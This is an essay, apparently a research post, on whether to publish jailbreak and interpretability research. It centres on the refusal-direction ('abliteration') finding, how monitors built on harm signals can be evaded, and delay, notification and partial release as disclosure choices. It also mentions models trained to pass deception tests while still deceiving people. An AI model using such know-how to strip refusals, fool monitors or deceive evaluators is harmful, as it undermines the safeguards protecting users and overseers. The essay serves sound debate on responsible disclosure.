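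Hobbhahn and Chan also warn that developers may train their models against published tests for deception. A model could then pass those tests and still deceive people in ways the tests don't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest keeping some tests unpublished. The same precaution would suit jailbreak defences. A developer could publish how a monitor works but keep some of the evaluation prompts private, so that nobody could tune an attack or a defence to them.

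Some comments on *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* raise serious objections to secrecy. One compares interpretability tools with cars and software libraries, which improved because many people used them and made small changes. If defences improve in the same way, restricting them to a small group could slow defenders more than attackers.

Another commenter thinks that understanding a network, aligning it and making it more capable all draw on the same knowledge, and that people often can't tell until years later what a finding will mainly be used for. That would make it hard to sort papers in advance. A third commenter accepts secrecy when there is a specific route to harm, as with some early research on nuclear fission, but not when someone merely suspects that a field could be dangerous.

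That last distinction is useful for jailbreaks. The 2024 paper demonstrated a method of removing refusal, which has a specific route to harm. It also studied how one suffix shifts attention in a small Qwen model, which has a much less direct route to harm. A general policy on "jailbreak research" would treat the two alike.

### What followed the 2024 paper

Arditi and colleagues made two claims about the effects of their method: that it would make removing refusal only slightly easier, and that it would not substantially change the risk from open models. A rough formula shows how they differ:

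added harm = (uses with the method − uses without it) × average harm per use

An easier method mainly affects the difference in the brackets. More capable open models raise the average harm per use, whatever method people choose. Suppose people would use altered models 1,000 times without the method and 3,000 times with it, and each use does one unit of harm. The method then adds 2,000 units. If more capable models triple the harm per use, the same method adds 6,000. This makes it difficult to divide the blame neatly between the method and the models.

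The claim about ease now looks too modest, given how quickly the number of abliterated models grew. The method saved little money, since fine-tuning was already cheap. The effort it saved probably mattered more, because the method needed no training run and was therefore easy for others to automate.

But the paper was only one cause of this growth. Other people popularised the method and built the tools, and developers kept releasing better open models to alter. The idea wasn't entirely new either. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work that weakened refusal by adding steering vectors or removing neurons important for safety, and two of them had posted early experiments on refusal in Llama-2 7B in 2023. Several groups were working on similar methods, so someone else would probably have found this one before long. In that case, the paper only made the growth happen sooner.

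There is much less evidence about the second claim, on overall risk, because upload counts do not measure use or harm. Many users may download an altered copy that someone else has made. For them, the number of different copies matters less than whether any copy exists, and a fine-tuned copy might have worked just as well. The claim remains unproven, though not refuted. Growing danger from more capable models does not count against it, because Arditi and colleagues predicted that too.

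Later ethics statements show a problem with judging each paper by the risk it adds. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning and found the extra risk small. In 2026, Bosco and Srinivasan compared theirs with abliteration, which by then had an "existing and active ecosystem", and concluded that it added a real but narrow risk, mainly for architectures that lacked removal tools. Each judgement is reasonable on its own. But each paper becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any author having to justify the total.

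### Access and fixes

How much publication helps defenders relative to attackers depends on the kind of finding. In the table, a "hosted" model is one the developer runs as a service, so users never receive the weights.

| Finding | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | Access needed | Can a fix reach released models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one direction stops refusals | Evidence of fragility and a target for training | Cheap removal of refusals | Weights, for both sides | Not copies already downloaded |
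| A harm signal persists under some jailbreaks | A monitor that needs little computing | A signal to keep low | Defenders need activations; attackers need weights for a precise attack, or repeated attempts without them | Hosted models only |
| One type of jailbreak weakens refusal in a known way | Ideas for steering and training | A possible guide to new prompts | Internals to study it; only text input to use a finished prompt | Hosted models only |
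| A refusal direction carries over between models | Better detection with few examples | Removal in models without existing tools | Internals of both models; weights to remove refusal permanently | Not copies already downloaded |
| A particular defence fails | A reason to repair or replace it | A known gap | Often only text input | Yes, where the developer runs the defence |

The third row matters for closed models only if prompts found on an open model also work on a closed one. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues described the evidence on this as unclear.

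A company that keeps its weights private can publish the design of a monitor without letting attackers calculate how a prompt will score. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done this with their probes.

Open weights shift the advantage to the attacker, because anyone can measure the same signals as the developer and test a published defence for as long as they like. Bosco and Srinivasan note that their technique requires access to the model's internals, paired examples and some fitting for each architecture, which would stop an outsider attacking a closed model. They admit that these requirements would not stop someone who wants to remove refusals from a downloaded model, because that person already has access and may be doing the rest by hand.

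Disclosing a jailbreak to the developer therefore helps least with open models, which are the easiest for outsiders to study. The developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model could act on a warning, and outsiders can report a prompt that works, but they usually can't see the activations that would explain why it works.

### Delay, notification and partial release

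Authors can delay a paper, notify developers or leave out some of the material. These options protect people in different ways.

Delaying publication helps only if someone uses the time to improve defenses. The developer of a hosted model might retrain a monitor before the details become public, and the developer of an open model might add protection to its next release. The delay also stops being useful once another group publishes the same finding, so if that would happen in six months, waiting a year gains six months at most.

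Notifying the developer suits a specific weakness in one deployed system, such as a prompt that gets past its monitor. It is much less suited to the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues found in all 13 models they studied, from several developers, and which had no known fix. The defences that Muhamed and colleagues compared in 2026 still did not reliably stop an adaptive attacker. If Arditi and colleagues had waited for a reliable fix, their 2024 finding would have stayed private for at least two years, and other people might have found and used it in that time.

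Withholding code is most useful when the code is hard to write. One short formula describes how to remove a direction, so withholding the code would have achieved little, and Arditi and colleagues released theirs. Working code for a complicated automated attack, however, could save an attacker weeks of effort. Researchers can describe how well such an attack works and what access it needs without releasing a ready-to-use version, although this makes the result harder for others to check.

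Cristofano released the code for transferring refusal removal but withheld the harmful prompts he used. Withholding them probably protects very little, because he describes them as standard safety-testing prompts and anyone can find similar ones in public test sets, while the code contains most of the difficult work. He also presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not something to deploy, which makes his purpose clear but doesn't limit how other people use it.

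Bosco and Srinivasan were more selective. They reported harmful replies only as overall rates, released no working jailbreaks, and said the material they released was mainly for detection and refusal. They had tested only published types of jailbreak on public models, so other researchers lost little by not having the harmful text. Their method for finding where to intervene had the most potential for misuse, but they published it in full because they could not explain the defence without it.

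Authors can also restrict who sees their work. Hobbhahn and Chan describe options ranging from private documents to specialist forums, preprints and major conferences. Sharing a risky result privately lets experienced researchers check it, but usually excludes newcomers to the field. A forum post is less private than it seems, since it can spread widely on social media. One contributor to their post wanted vetting and confidentiality agreements so that different organisations could share sensitive findings safely.

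Developers can make publication less dangerous by designing defences that don't depend on secrecy. Barez and colleagues recommend using several independent safeguards and testing them against adversaries who know exactly how they work. Developers can then find failures before relying on a defence, and publishing the design of one that passes gives attackers less help.

Some researchers think that choosing what to research matters more than setting rules for publication. In an opinion included in the 2023 post, Stephen Casper argued that it is often better not to do work that is too risky to publish. Neel Nanda, who later co-wrote the 2024 paper on refusal, agreed that the choice of research matters more, but opposed secrecy in general because he thought interpretability needed many more people working on it.

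That choice is hard to make in advance. For example, the research on the refusal direction began as an attempt to understand how Llama-2 7B refuses requests, according to the acknowledgements in the 2024 paper. Arditi and colleagues discovered only later that removing a single direction was enough to stop models from refusing.
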